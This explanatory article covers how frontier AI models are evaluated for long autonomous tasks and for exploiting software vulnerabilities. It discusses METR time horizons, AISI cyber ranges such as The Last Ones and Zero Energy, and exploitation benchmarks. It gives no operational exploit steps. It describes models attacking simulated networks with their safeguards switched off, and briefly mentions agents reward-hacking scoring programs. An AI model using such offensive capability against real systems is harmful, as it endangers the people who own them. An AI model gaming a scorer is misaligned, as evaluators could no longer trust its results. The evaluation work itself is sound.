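# Long Autonomous Tasks and Vulnerability Exploitation in Frontier AI Evaluations

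## What are the two kinds of test, and why are they kept apart?

Frontier AI evaluations test what the most capable AI models can do. Government bodies, specialist firms and the companies that build the models all run these evaluations. Much of the work concerns computer security, where the same skills can be used to defend systems or attack them.

Evaluators use separate tests for two abilities and usually report the results under separate headings. The first is the ability to complete, without help, a task that would take a person hours, which involves planning, acting, and noticing and recovering from problems. The second is the ability to turn a particular software flaw into a working attack. The tests overlap, so it takes some care to tell what a given score measures.

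### The basic terms

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An *agent* is a model that works in a loop with tools, issuing a command, reading the result and then issuing the next command. The software around the model is the *harness*, which many authors call a scaffold. It passes commands to a computer, returns the output, stores the agent's instructions and any memory, and enforces limits. One common limit is the *token budget*, the most text a model may read and write in one attempt, measured in the short chunks of text, called tokens, that models process. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, allowed 2.5 million tokens per task in one set of security tests and up to 100 million in another, according to its May 2026 publication *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* A score therefore reflects the harness and budget as well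 as the model.

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software or its configuration that could let someone do something they should not be able to do. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) calls a vulnerability by itself "not yet an attack". An *exploit* is a working use of that flaw with a real security effect, such as reading a private file or running code on another person's machine.

A *zero-day* is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maintainers. No fix exists, so installing updates does not help. Known flaws still matter, because a fix (a *patch*) takes time to reach every machine, and attackers can get a good idea of what was wrong from the patch itself.

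Evaluators also need proof that an attack worked. The usual proof is a *flag*, a hidden string of characters that an agent can read only after breaking in. A *capture-the-flag task* is a self-contained security puzzle that ends with a flag. Some reports use the word slightly differently. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a simulated network in which nine flags mark points along one long attack. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses "flag" for each of 16 stages of exploitation that a grading program checks off.

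### Finding, reproducing, exploiting and using a flaw

"Hacking ability" covers at least four activities, and a model can be good at one and poor at the next.

An agent asked to *find* flaws gets a program and no hint of where they are. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 software projects, and in its hardest setting the agent receives only the source code. Conventional tools are slow at finding flaws too. Wang and colleagues cite a median of 324 days for automated testing with random inputs to reveal flaws in projects of the kind CyberGym draws on.

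CyberGym's main task is to *reproduce* a known flaw. The agent gets the code and a short description of the flaw, and must write an input, called a *proof of concept*, that triggers it. Evaluators check the input mechanically by running it on the program before and after the patch. It must crash only the unpatched version, because an input that crashes both has triggered something other than the described flaw. Human experts need about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from public reports.

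A crash shows only that a program goes wrong. To *exploit* a flaw, an attacker has to make the program go wrong in a chosen way, which is much harder. ExploitGym starts roughly where CyberGym ends. The agent already has an input that triggers the flaw, and must extend it until the agent can run code with privileges it should not have. Lee and Brumley tested both triggering and exploiting on 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. In May 2026 the eight publicly available models they tested could routinely reach the faulty code and trigger crashes, but under the standard harness none ran arbitrary code. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was not then public, did so on 18 of the 41. If they had counted a crash as success, much of that difference would probably have disappeared.

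Using an exploit within a larger operation is another separate task. An intruder who controls one machine still has to look around, work out where to go next, get there and repeat the process. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, describes a simulated 32-step attack, from reconnaissance to control of a whole company network. AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. Some of that work, such as reconnaissance, is not exploitation.

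Benchmarks cover different stages of this chain. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) covers discovery, proof of concept and patching, which is the defender's job, for 920 real vulnerabilities. BountyBench, a benchmark of flaws in web applications, has separate pass-or-fail tasks for detecting, exploiting and patching. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a developer's report on training models for security work, sorts the public benchmarks into reproduction, capture-the-flag and full exploit development. A "success rate" on real vulnerabilities may therefore refer to crashes in one paper and takeovers in another.

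In practice, the two kinds of test can overlap. Wang and colleagues found that CyberGym agents told to reproduce one flaw sometimes triggered another, and accidentally discovered ten zero-days this way. In ExploitGym, the agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 of them through the assigned flaw. A test of exploiting flaws can therefore become a test of finding them unless the scoring rule excludes such cases. ExploitGym excludes them by having a second AI agent read the record of each attempt and judge whether the exploit relied on the assigned flaw.

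### Two axes for sorting the tests

Most tests can be classified by how long the task would take a human expert and how much the evaluators tell the agent about the vulnerability.

Length is the natural scale for general software tasks, which need not involve a vulnerability. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a study from the non-profit METR, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed human experts on such tasks so that they could express a model's ability as a *time horizon*, the length of task it completes with a stated probability. They attribute the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use, none of which is specific to security. AISI treats software engineering as a skill related to cyber work but broader.

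CyberGym's difficulty levels differ in how much information the agent gets. At level 0 the agent gets only the unpatched code. Level 1 adds a written description of the flaw, level 2 adds a trace of where in the code the crash happens, and level 3 adds the patch and the repaired code. Exploitation benchmarks provide an amount of information closer to CyberGym's higher levels, but they differ in what they include. ExploitGym's agents get a description and a triggering input but by default no patch. ExploitBench's agents get a description and the patch but no triggering input, so they have to reproduce the flaw themselves before they can start on the exploit.

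Capture-the-flag tasks fall in between. The agent knows that a small target has some weakness and must find and exploit it. The longest task in AISI's suite of such narrow tests would take an expert 12 hours. A *cyber range* is a larger, simulated network of machines, services and vulnerabilities in which the agent must link many steps to reach a goal.

| Type of test | Length in expert time | What the agent knows about the flaw beforehand |
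|---|---|---|
| General software task | Minutes to hours | Nothing; there need be no flaw |
| Capture-the-flag task | Up to about half a day | A small target has a weakness somewhere |
| Exploitation benchmark | No standard figure; evaluators cap hours or turns | A description, plus a triggering input or the patch |
| Cyber range | About 20 hours in one much-used case | Little; the agent must locate weaknesses on the way |
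| Open-ended real target | No standard figure | Nothing; the agent may need to discover a new flaw |

The security firm Irregular runs several of these types of test on the same model. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, covers short, well-scoped "Atomic Challenges", multi-stage scenarios that require planning and recovering from failures, and a suite named FrontierCyber. FrontierCyber gives the agent a concrete goal against current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws, so the agent may need to exploit a new vulnerability or a known one. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, solved 20 of the 22 Atomic Challenges at least once, succeeded on average 59% of the time in the scenarios, and solved 86 of FrontierCyber's 226 challenges. An average of these figures would not mean much because they measure success on different kinds of task.

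The two types overlap more than the table suggests, because a hard exploit can itself be a long task. When Wang and colleagues raised ExploitGym's limit from two hours to six, Claude Mythos Preview kept producing new exploits well past two hours, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 had nearly stopped after thirty minutes. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a difference in sustained reasoning. If they are right, the two models perform differently on an exploitation benchmark partly because one is better at sustaining a long effort.

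A long operation may also require new exploits. Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range so far, has stronger security controls than the 32-step network and no deliberately planted way in, so a model has to find weaknesses to finish it. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which AISI published on 1 December, reports that both models got through in every completed run, using attack paths the builders had not intended. The models ran without their cyber *safeguards*, the refusals, filters and monitors that stop a public model from giving harmful help.

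### From chat questions to simulated networks

AISI began tracking cyber ability in 2023 by asking models questions in chat. The answers show what a model knows, but they give little evidence of whether it can complete tasks on a real machine, where commands can fail or return unexpected output.

Capture-the-flag puzzles, which came next, give an agent a working target and count a correct flag as success, so no human has to mark the attempt. AISI's trends report shows that in late 2023 models succeeded less than 9% of the time on apprentice-level tasks. No model completed an expert-level task, which typically requires more than ten years' experience, until 2025. By April 2026, Mythos Preview was succeeding on 73% of attempts at that level. Scores like these approach *saturation*, where results are so close to the maximum that a test no longer separates models. RAND's *AI agents put offensive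 cyber within reach of novices* suggests that capture-the-flag tests may be close to saturation and recommends moving on to environments with active defenders.

Evaluators criticised the puzzles' scope as well as their difficulty. AISI says that even expert-level puzzles test specific skills "in isolation", whereas real attacks chain dozens of steps across many machines. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* similarly distinguishes an *atomic task*, a focused piece of work on a single problem, from a full operation that can take an expert weeks or months. Ranges addressed this criticism by making the task longer. Exploitation benchmarks instead replaced the puzzle's small artificial target with real software, sometimes with its modern defences left on. Both approaches were in use by the spring of 2026.

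There were practical reasons not to merge the results. In May 2026, AISI had a large body of narrow tasks and had timed human experts on over a third of them. It had only two ranges, so it left them out of its time-horizon estimates. The token budgets for the two kinds of test also differed by a factor of forty.

Separate results also help evaluators diagnose why a model failed. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* reports that models commonly do well on individual tasks, such as writing code or analysing a network, but fail when they have to put such tasks in sequence or repair errors they caused themselves. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that when an agent stalls halfway through a simulated network, the record of its progress does not show whether it lacked the security skill for that step or the ability to sustain a long plan. Results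 on narrow tasks give the evaluator some basis for guessing which.

A model can do poorly on one kind of test and still have some success on the other. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports exploit development and the simulated network under separate headings. Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, but it completed the 32-step network in one of ten attempts. One plausible explanation is that the network, which has an intentional attack path and no active defenders, requires persistence more than difficult exploits.

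Developers' safety rules can also keep the abilities apart. OpenAI counts a model as "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can either find and build working zero-day exploits for many hardened, critical real-world systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish given only a high-level goal.

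## How is the length of task a model can finish measured?

Ordinary benchmark scores are percentages, and percentages from different tests can't be compared directly. A model that scores 45% on a hard exam may well be more capable than one that scores 90% on an easy exam. METR's time horizon, introduced in March 2025, avoids this problem by placing very different models on one scale, the time human experts need to complete a task. METR publishes its estimates in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Lee (2026) used this scale to compare two OpenAI models released about six years apart. GPT-2 could complete tasks that take a human expert about two seconds, and GPT-5 could complete tasks that take about three hours, or roughly 5,400 times as long.

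A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, though people often misread it as how long an agent can keep working. The agent's own working time does not enter the calculation. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer steps. They often write code in one go and have less to look up.

### Timing the human experts

METR uses tasks from HCAST, a collection of software tasks; RE-Bench, a smaller set of machine-learning research problems; and a group of short tasks it wrote for this measurement. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The easiest, such as a factual question about a programming language's syntax, take a person a few seconds. In one task that takes about eight hours, the programmer has to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for graphics chips.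 The hardest tasks take about 30 hours. Every task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result.

A long task has to be a single piece of work. METR has in mind something like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes another problem and the programmer has to remember what has already failed. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

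METR pays professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis by two Berkeley statisticians, puts the typical number of human attempts at about four per task. METR drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. For example, if one person took two hours and another took eight, the geometric mean would be four hours and the ordinary average five. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times, for instance because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's figure instead.

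### Running the model

Next, the model attempts the same tasks in a harness. METR's staff first use a small development set to choose the harness and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run the agent six times on each task in a larger test set, up to a limit on tokens and time. In the original version, each model had about eight runs per task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. Repetition matters because an agent can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next.

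The final fit counts each run as either a success or a failure. Before accepting the scores, METR staff check that the agent had enough tokens and look for *reward hacks*, attempts that satisfy the scoring program without doing the intended work. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, which several people then review, changing scores where necessary. METR says the roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but broken infrastructure and faulty tasks usually make the process take at least one or two weeks.

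### Fitting the curve

METR now has a human time for each task and a list of the model's successes and failures. For each model it fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that keeps predicted probabilities between 0 and 1. Nguyen and Fithian write METR's original formula as

$$\log\left(\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)}\right)=\alpha-\beta\log_2(t)$$

Here $p(t)$ is the probability that the model completes a task that takes a human expert time $t$. The left-hand side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success (the log-odds), which is zero when success and failure are equally likely and positive when success is more likely. The parameter $\alpha$ reflects the model's general level of ability, and the slope $\beta$ is how much the log-odds fall each time task length doubles. The fit uses the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that best match the recorded results, with less weight on tasks from large families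 so that many variants of one problem do not dominate.

The horizon for any reliability $q$ comes from solving the formula for $t$:

$$t_q=2^{\left(\alpha-\log\frac{q}{1-q}\right)/\beta}$$

At a 50% chance of success, the log-odds are zero, so the 50% horizon is $t_{50}=2^{\alpha/\beta}$. At 80%, the odds are four to one, and their natural logarithm is about 1.386, so the 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon by a factor of $2^{1.386/\beta}$.

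Take an invented model with a slope of 0.6 and a 50% horizon of 10 hours. Dividing 1.386 by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, and 2 to the power of 2.31 is about 5. The 80% horizon is therefore about a fifth of 10 hours, or 2 hours. The rest of this invented model's curve looks like this:

| Task length in human time | Log-odds of success | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.99 | 88% |
| 2 hours | 1.39 | 80% |
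| 5 hours | 0.60 | 65% |
| 10 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 20 hours | −0.60 | 35% |
| 40 hours | −1.20 | 23% |

The model's success rate declines gradually as tasks get longer, with no sharp drop at 10 hours. It would fail a fifth of two-hour tasks and still complete almost a quarter of 40-hour tasks. How gradual the decline is depends on the slope. With the same 50% horizon, the 80% horizon would be 3.8 hours at a slope of 1.0 and only 54 minutes at a slope of 0.4. Two models with the same 50% horizon could therefore differ greatly in reliability.

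The 99% horizon of the invented model would be about three minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons for real models because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and because a few broken tasks could badly distort the result.

A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can also succeed every time on some and fail every time on others. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes and examined its results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had results that varied between runs on the rest. For a particular two-hour task, "50%" therefore mostly reflects uncertainty about which group the task belongs to.

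To track progress, METR plots each model's horizon against its release date and fits an exponential trend, which gives a doubling time. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, the release date is not used to estimate a model's horizon, so the logistic fit does not assume that horizons grow over time.

### METR's suite and estimates

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because descriptions were confusing, tasks were easy to game or the scoring had errors. The number of tasks estimated to take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved to a different evaluation framework, which changed the time horizon estimates much less than the new tasks did.

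METR published the estimates below at different times, all on the enlarged suite. The ranges are its confidence intervals.

| Model | Developer | 50% time horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | OpenAI | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | OpenAI | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
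| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Anthropic | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

Changing the tasks raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55% and lowered that of the March 2023 GPT-4 by 35%, which made the trend steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old suite and 131 days on the new one. For all models since 2019 it stayed at about 196 days, although METR had to reuse the old estimates for the earliest models. For models released since 2024 it was 89 days. The horizon grows 3.6-fold in a year if it doubles every 196 days and 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days, so any extrapolation depends heavily on the starting date chosen.

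In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February, two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its horizon was estimated at 12 hours. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) considered her forecast much too conservative, though she did not take the 12-hour figure literally.

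The estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, at least 16 hours, followed in May. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR notes on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. "At least" therefore reflects the limit of what the suite can measure. The true value could be below 16 hours, since the interval extends down to 8.5 hours.

On 20 November 2026, METR updated its time horizon plot in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which also presents other evidence about the use of AI in AI research. The update adds more open-ended tasks, as well as tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom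 America, 2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review.

METR sometimes judges a new model mainly on evidence other than a time horizon. When METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before release, it considered the model "a substantial step above" the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. It based this judgement primarily on one task, a version of a contest to train a small language model quickly, and on what Anthropic told it in a questionnaire and an interview.

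### The same method applied to security tasks

AISI uses the method on its suite of narrow security tasks, with a reliability threshold of 80% and a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. In one estimate, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed within that cap 80% of the time on security tasks that take experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in the suite. This figure is not comparable with METR's 50% horizons. For the invented model above, raising the threshold from 50% to 80% would alone cut the horizon to a fifth.

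AISI uses these horizons to measure autonomy, but the tasks require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in a target system. Some involve web applications, and others involve reverse engineering, which means working out how a program behaves from its finished form. A model can therefore reach a longer horizon by getting better at sustained work, learning more about exploitation, or both. On 16-minute tasks, security skill probably matters more than endurance. Endurance may matter more on tasks of eight or twelve hours, but the suite has few of those.

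In November 2025 AISI estimated that cyber time horizons were doubling every 8 months, at both the 50% and the 80% threshold. By February 2026 it estimated that the 80% horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer) appeared. At the earlier rate the horizon grows about 2.8-fold a year, and at the newer rate almost 6-fold. To check whether the newer estimate depended on any one model, AISI recalculated it leaving out one model at a time, and it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

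Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the beginning of a faster trend, partly because its suite had too few tasks that were hard enough for them. Only six tasks take experts eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth as well once AISI lifted the token cap. A logistic fit needs failures to locate the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 80%, and these models rarely failed. Without the cap, AISI could not calculate horizons for such models, so it keeps the cap even though this understates what they can do.

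AISI compared its doubling time of 4.7 months with METR's results for software tasks. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's 80% horizons since late 2024, or 4.0 months with Mythos Preview included. METR's own figure of 89 days is shorter because it covers 50% horizons and a different range of models. The similar doubling times of 4.7 and 4.2 months are some evidence that the security trend is not specific to AISI's tasks. However, the two measures are not fully independent, because METR's suite also contains cybersecurity tasks.

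The overlap matters most where METR has few tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the original suite, observes that the range of lengths most relevant to the leading models contained 14 tasks, most of them capture-the-flag puzzles and machine-learning problems. A developer that trained its models heavily on such tasks could raise their horizon noticeably with one or two extra successes. The critique argues that developers have commercial reasons to train on these skills, and that this makes the chart a poor guide to other kinds of work. It does not accuse any developer of training on them to improve its position on the chart.

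### The shortage of long tasks

METR's intervals become very wide near the top of the suite, especially on the upper side. A model's horizon cannot be much longer than the length above which it fails most tasks, but when a model solves many of the longest tasks available, there is little data to rule out a far longer horizon. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 to about 8 or 20 hours. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy".

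METR accepts this objection and has tried to answer it by adding tasks. The larger suite narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5, reducing its upper bound from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. METR also notes that its intervals show how much an estimate might change with an entirely new set of tasks. When two models attempt the same tasks, an unusually hard task counts against both, so their ranking can be more certain than the intervals suggest.

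Longer tasks are expensive to add. METR pays at least 50 dollars an hour, so Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least 8,000 dollars. Recruiting people may be a bigger problem than paying them, because the task would take a month of full-time work, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take that much time away from their jobs.

How the long tasks are modelled statistically matters less than how many there are. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), capping task length at eight hours lowered 50% horizons by 10 to 15%, which is small compared with the uncertainty in an estimate whose interval runs from 5 to 66 hours.

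### How reliable are the human times?

METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the enlarged suite and used estimates for the other 26. In the old suite, it had measured times for 6 of the 14 longest tasks. Any error in these times directly affects the horizon, because METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human.

The measured times may be too long or too short. METR thinks they are probably too long, because the experts it hires lack the background that a professional would have in their own job. It suggests reading a two-hour task as one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours. Leaving out failed attempts, however, lowers the average, because someone who gave up after six hours would presumably have needed longer to finish.

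In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis to see how much this matters. Accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%. Treating the human times as uncertain widened the intervals by 14%. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, horizons would move up or down by a factor of 2.3.

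Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis, as one would expect if the errors are similar at all task lengths. If every human time were twice what it should be, every model's horizon would also be doubled, and the doubling time would stay the same. The trend would be distorted only if the error changed with task length, for example if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. ErnestScribbler could not test for that and asked METR for the data.

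Nguyen and Fithian found a different problem with the scale. METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. The two statisticians instead estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 models. The result was close to METR's assumption for most lengths, but between 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer were hardly any harder for models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their version predicts held-out results better than a variant of METR's formula that gives every model the same slope. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they advise reading the horizons together with plots of difficulty against human time.

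### Clean tasks and ordinary work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a program to check the answer. Lee observes that workplace tasks, by contrast, tend to depend on other tasks and people, that goals change along the way, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the work was any good. He expects these complications to matter more as tasks grow from hours to weeks.

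METR agrees with most of this. It warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do eight hours of an experienced employee's work. Its own studies found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when they are assessed on the quality of the whole result, not just on what a program can check. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains but different horizons, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

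*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates the gap between benchmark horizons and those implied by data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. Extrapolating METR's scale gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026. Naam's figure for OpenAI's internal work was about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter. When Naam compared the same models in both sets of data, the ratio fell to 33.

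Naam reconstructed the 26.7-hour figure from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, so it is not a METR measurement. Naam acknowledges the objection that this index may not be the ideal measure, and also considers the objection that some tasks in the companies' data may have been impossible, which would shorten the internal horizon however good the model was. The exact ratio therefore deserves little weight, but its direction fits METR's finding that agents do worse on messier work.

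METR's November 2026 update includes tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, as Newsroom America reports.

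## How do simulated networks test a whole operation?

A cyber range is a single very long task that evaluators have the same model attempt several times, whereas a time horizon summarises results on hundreds of tasks. In the spring of 2026 AISI had two ranges, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, both modelled on small company networks without active defences. In December it published results from a third, Zero Energy, which has much stronger protection.

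### How a range works

The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step network, has about 20 machines in four separate sections, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Its builders deliberately left weaknesses in it, and the 32 steps follow a route through them from the agent's starting point to the goal.

An attacker targeting a real company first has to get into its network. AISI's first two ranges skip this step and start the agent inside the network, without any usernames or passwords. In The Last Ones, the agent's goal is to take control of the whole network.

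McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that the agent learns whether it has reached the final goal, but not whether it has completed any of the earlier steps. An agent that has spent hours on one approach has to judge for itself whether it is making progress.

Each run has a budget of up to 100 million tokens. Because an agent re-reads much of its earlier work each time it issues a command, a long run can use tens of millions of tokens without producing much new text. If the agent runs out, it still gets credit for the steps it completed.

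*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) scores an agent by the number of machines it fully controls. This measures how widely an attack spread, whereas AISI's count of steps measures how far the agent got along one route. In the better of two sessions on the study's simulated company network, the agent ended in control of 11 of the 13 machines it had discovered. That is 85% of the discovered machines but only about 55% of the whole network, which has about 20 machines.

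### Average steps and full completion

AISI reports both the average number of steps a model completes and the number of runs in which it reaches the end. The two figures can give quite different impressions.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, which would take a person about 20 hours. It finished in 3 of 10 runs and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps over 10 runs and never finished.

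Mythos Preview got about six steps further than Opus 4.6 on average, but most of that lead came from the three runs it completed. Those runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed in total. Its other seven runs averaged about 18 steps, only about two more than Opus 4.6's average.

A simple model shows why completion rates can rise so quickly. Suppose an agent has the same chance $p$ of completing each step, and its run ends the first time it fails. Its chance of finishing all 32 steps is $p^{32}$, and the average number of steps it completes is $p+p^2+\dots+p^{32}$.

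| Chance of completing each step | Average steps completed | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 3% |
| 95% | 15 | 19% |
| 98% | 23 | 52% |
| 99% | 27 | 72% |

If the agent's success rate on each step rises from 95% to 98%, its average score rises by about half, but it finishes almost three times as often. Real runs are less regular because some steps are much harder than others, and an agent that fails at a step can keep trying until its budget runs out.

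The average number of steps completed is more useful than the completion rate for comparing weaker models, because none of them finish. But it weights easy and hard steps equally, so an agent that completes 16 of 32 steps has not necessarily done half of the work.

### Why Cooling Tower was hard to interpret

Average scores are also limited because an agent stuck at one step provides no evidence about later steps. This mattered for Cooling Tower, AISI's range for *operational technology*, the computers that control physical equipment in places such as factories and power stations.

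Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower in April. It got stuck in the parts of the range that consist of ordinary office IT, so AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. The failure was evidence of a weakness in the kind of work that The Last Ones also tests, but it gave little information about how well the model could attack industrial systems.

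In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. A complete run includes the industrial part, so this is evidence that the model can sometimes handle industrial systems, at least the ones in this range. The seven failures are harder to interpret without knowing where each run stopped. If all seven ended in the office network, the model could be very good at the industrial part and still have a completion rate of 30%.

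### How much can ten runs show?

The newer version of Mythos Preview also did better on The Last Ones, finishing in 6 of 10 runs. It was a later *checkpoint*, a copy of the model saved further into its development. AISI concluded that a model's measured ability can change noticeably without a new release. A score therefore applies to the checkpoint the evaluators tested, which may differ from other versions with the same name.

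GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs, according to the same report from May. Shortly before, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported AISI's first published count for the model, which was 2 of 10. The one extra success moved GPT-5.5 from slightly behind the April version of Mythos Preview to level with it.

The increase from 3 to 6 completions in 10 runs could easily be due to chance. A standard 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 7% to 65% for 3 completions and about 26% to 88% for 6. These ranges overlap a great deal, so the increase alone would be weak evidence that the newer checkpoint was better. The first completion of Cooling Tower strengthens the evidence that it was.

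Some older models had even fewer runs at the full budget. AISI ran Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fifteen times each with up to 10 million tokens, but only five times each with up to 100 million.

More runs would narrow these intervals, but they would not show how a model performs on other networks. A model that happens to be good at exploiting the weaknesses in The Last Ones will score well every time it attempts that range. McFadyen and colleagues left The Last Ones out of their analysis of which tasks only newer models can solve, because the range is only one task. AISI had two ranges, so it could check only roughly whether a model's performance carries over to other networks.

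It is also unclear how much the 100-million-token limit held the models back. In April, AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit. McFadyen and colleagues studied the newer checkpoint and found that its average progress levelled off before the limit, short of all 32 steps. They counted a model as having levelled off if its progress near the limit rose by less than one percentage point, or about a third of a step, for each tenfold increase in tokens. Sonnet 4.5 also levelled off, probably because the range was too hard for it. The other three models they examined were still improving.

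AISI nevertheless wrote in its own report on the newer checkpoint that a larger budget would probably improve performance, especially for recent models. The two statements are hard to reconcile fully. The newer checkpoint may either finish with tokens to spare or get stuck in a way that more tokens rarely fix, in which case its average would stop rising even though some runs still failed.

### Zero Energy, a hardened network

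AISI intended its next hard range, Zero Energy, to last for some time. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and that the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cybersecurity authority, helped review its security architecture.

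The network has separate sections for corporate, management and research systems. Its protections include signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and software on the machines that monitors for signs of an attack. Its builders did not plant an attack path. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the aim is to test whether models can discover and exploit one by themselves in a network that experts have reviewed for security.

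The agents started with a connection to the network but no login details. Their goal was administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section, which they had to prove by obtaining one particular administrator secret. AISI gave them no guidance beyond this objective. It tested three OpenAI models, all with their cyber safeguards switched off.

| Model | Runs that reached the goal | Median time | Median cost |
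|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | 168 dollars |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | 429 dollars |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

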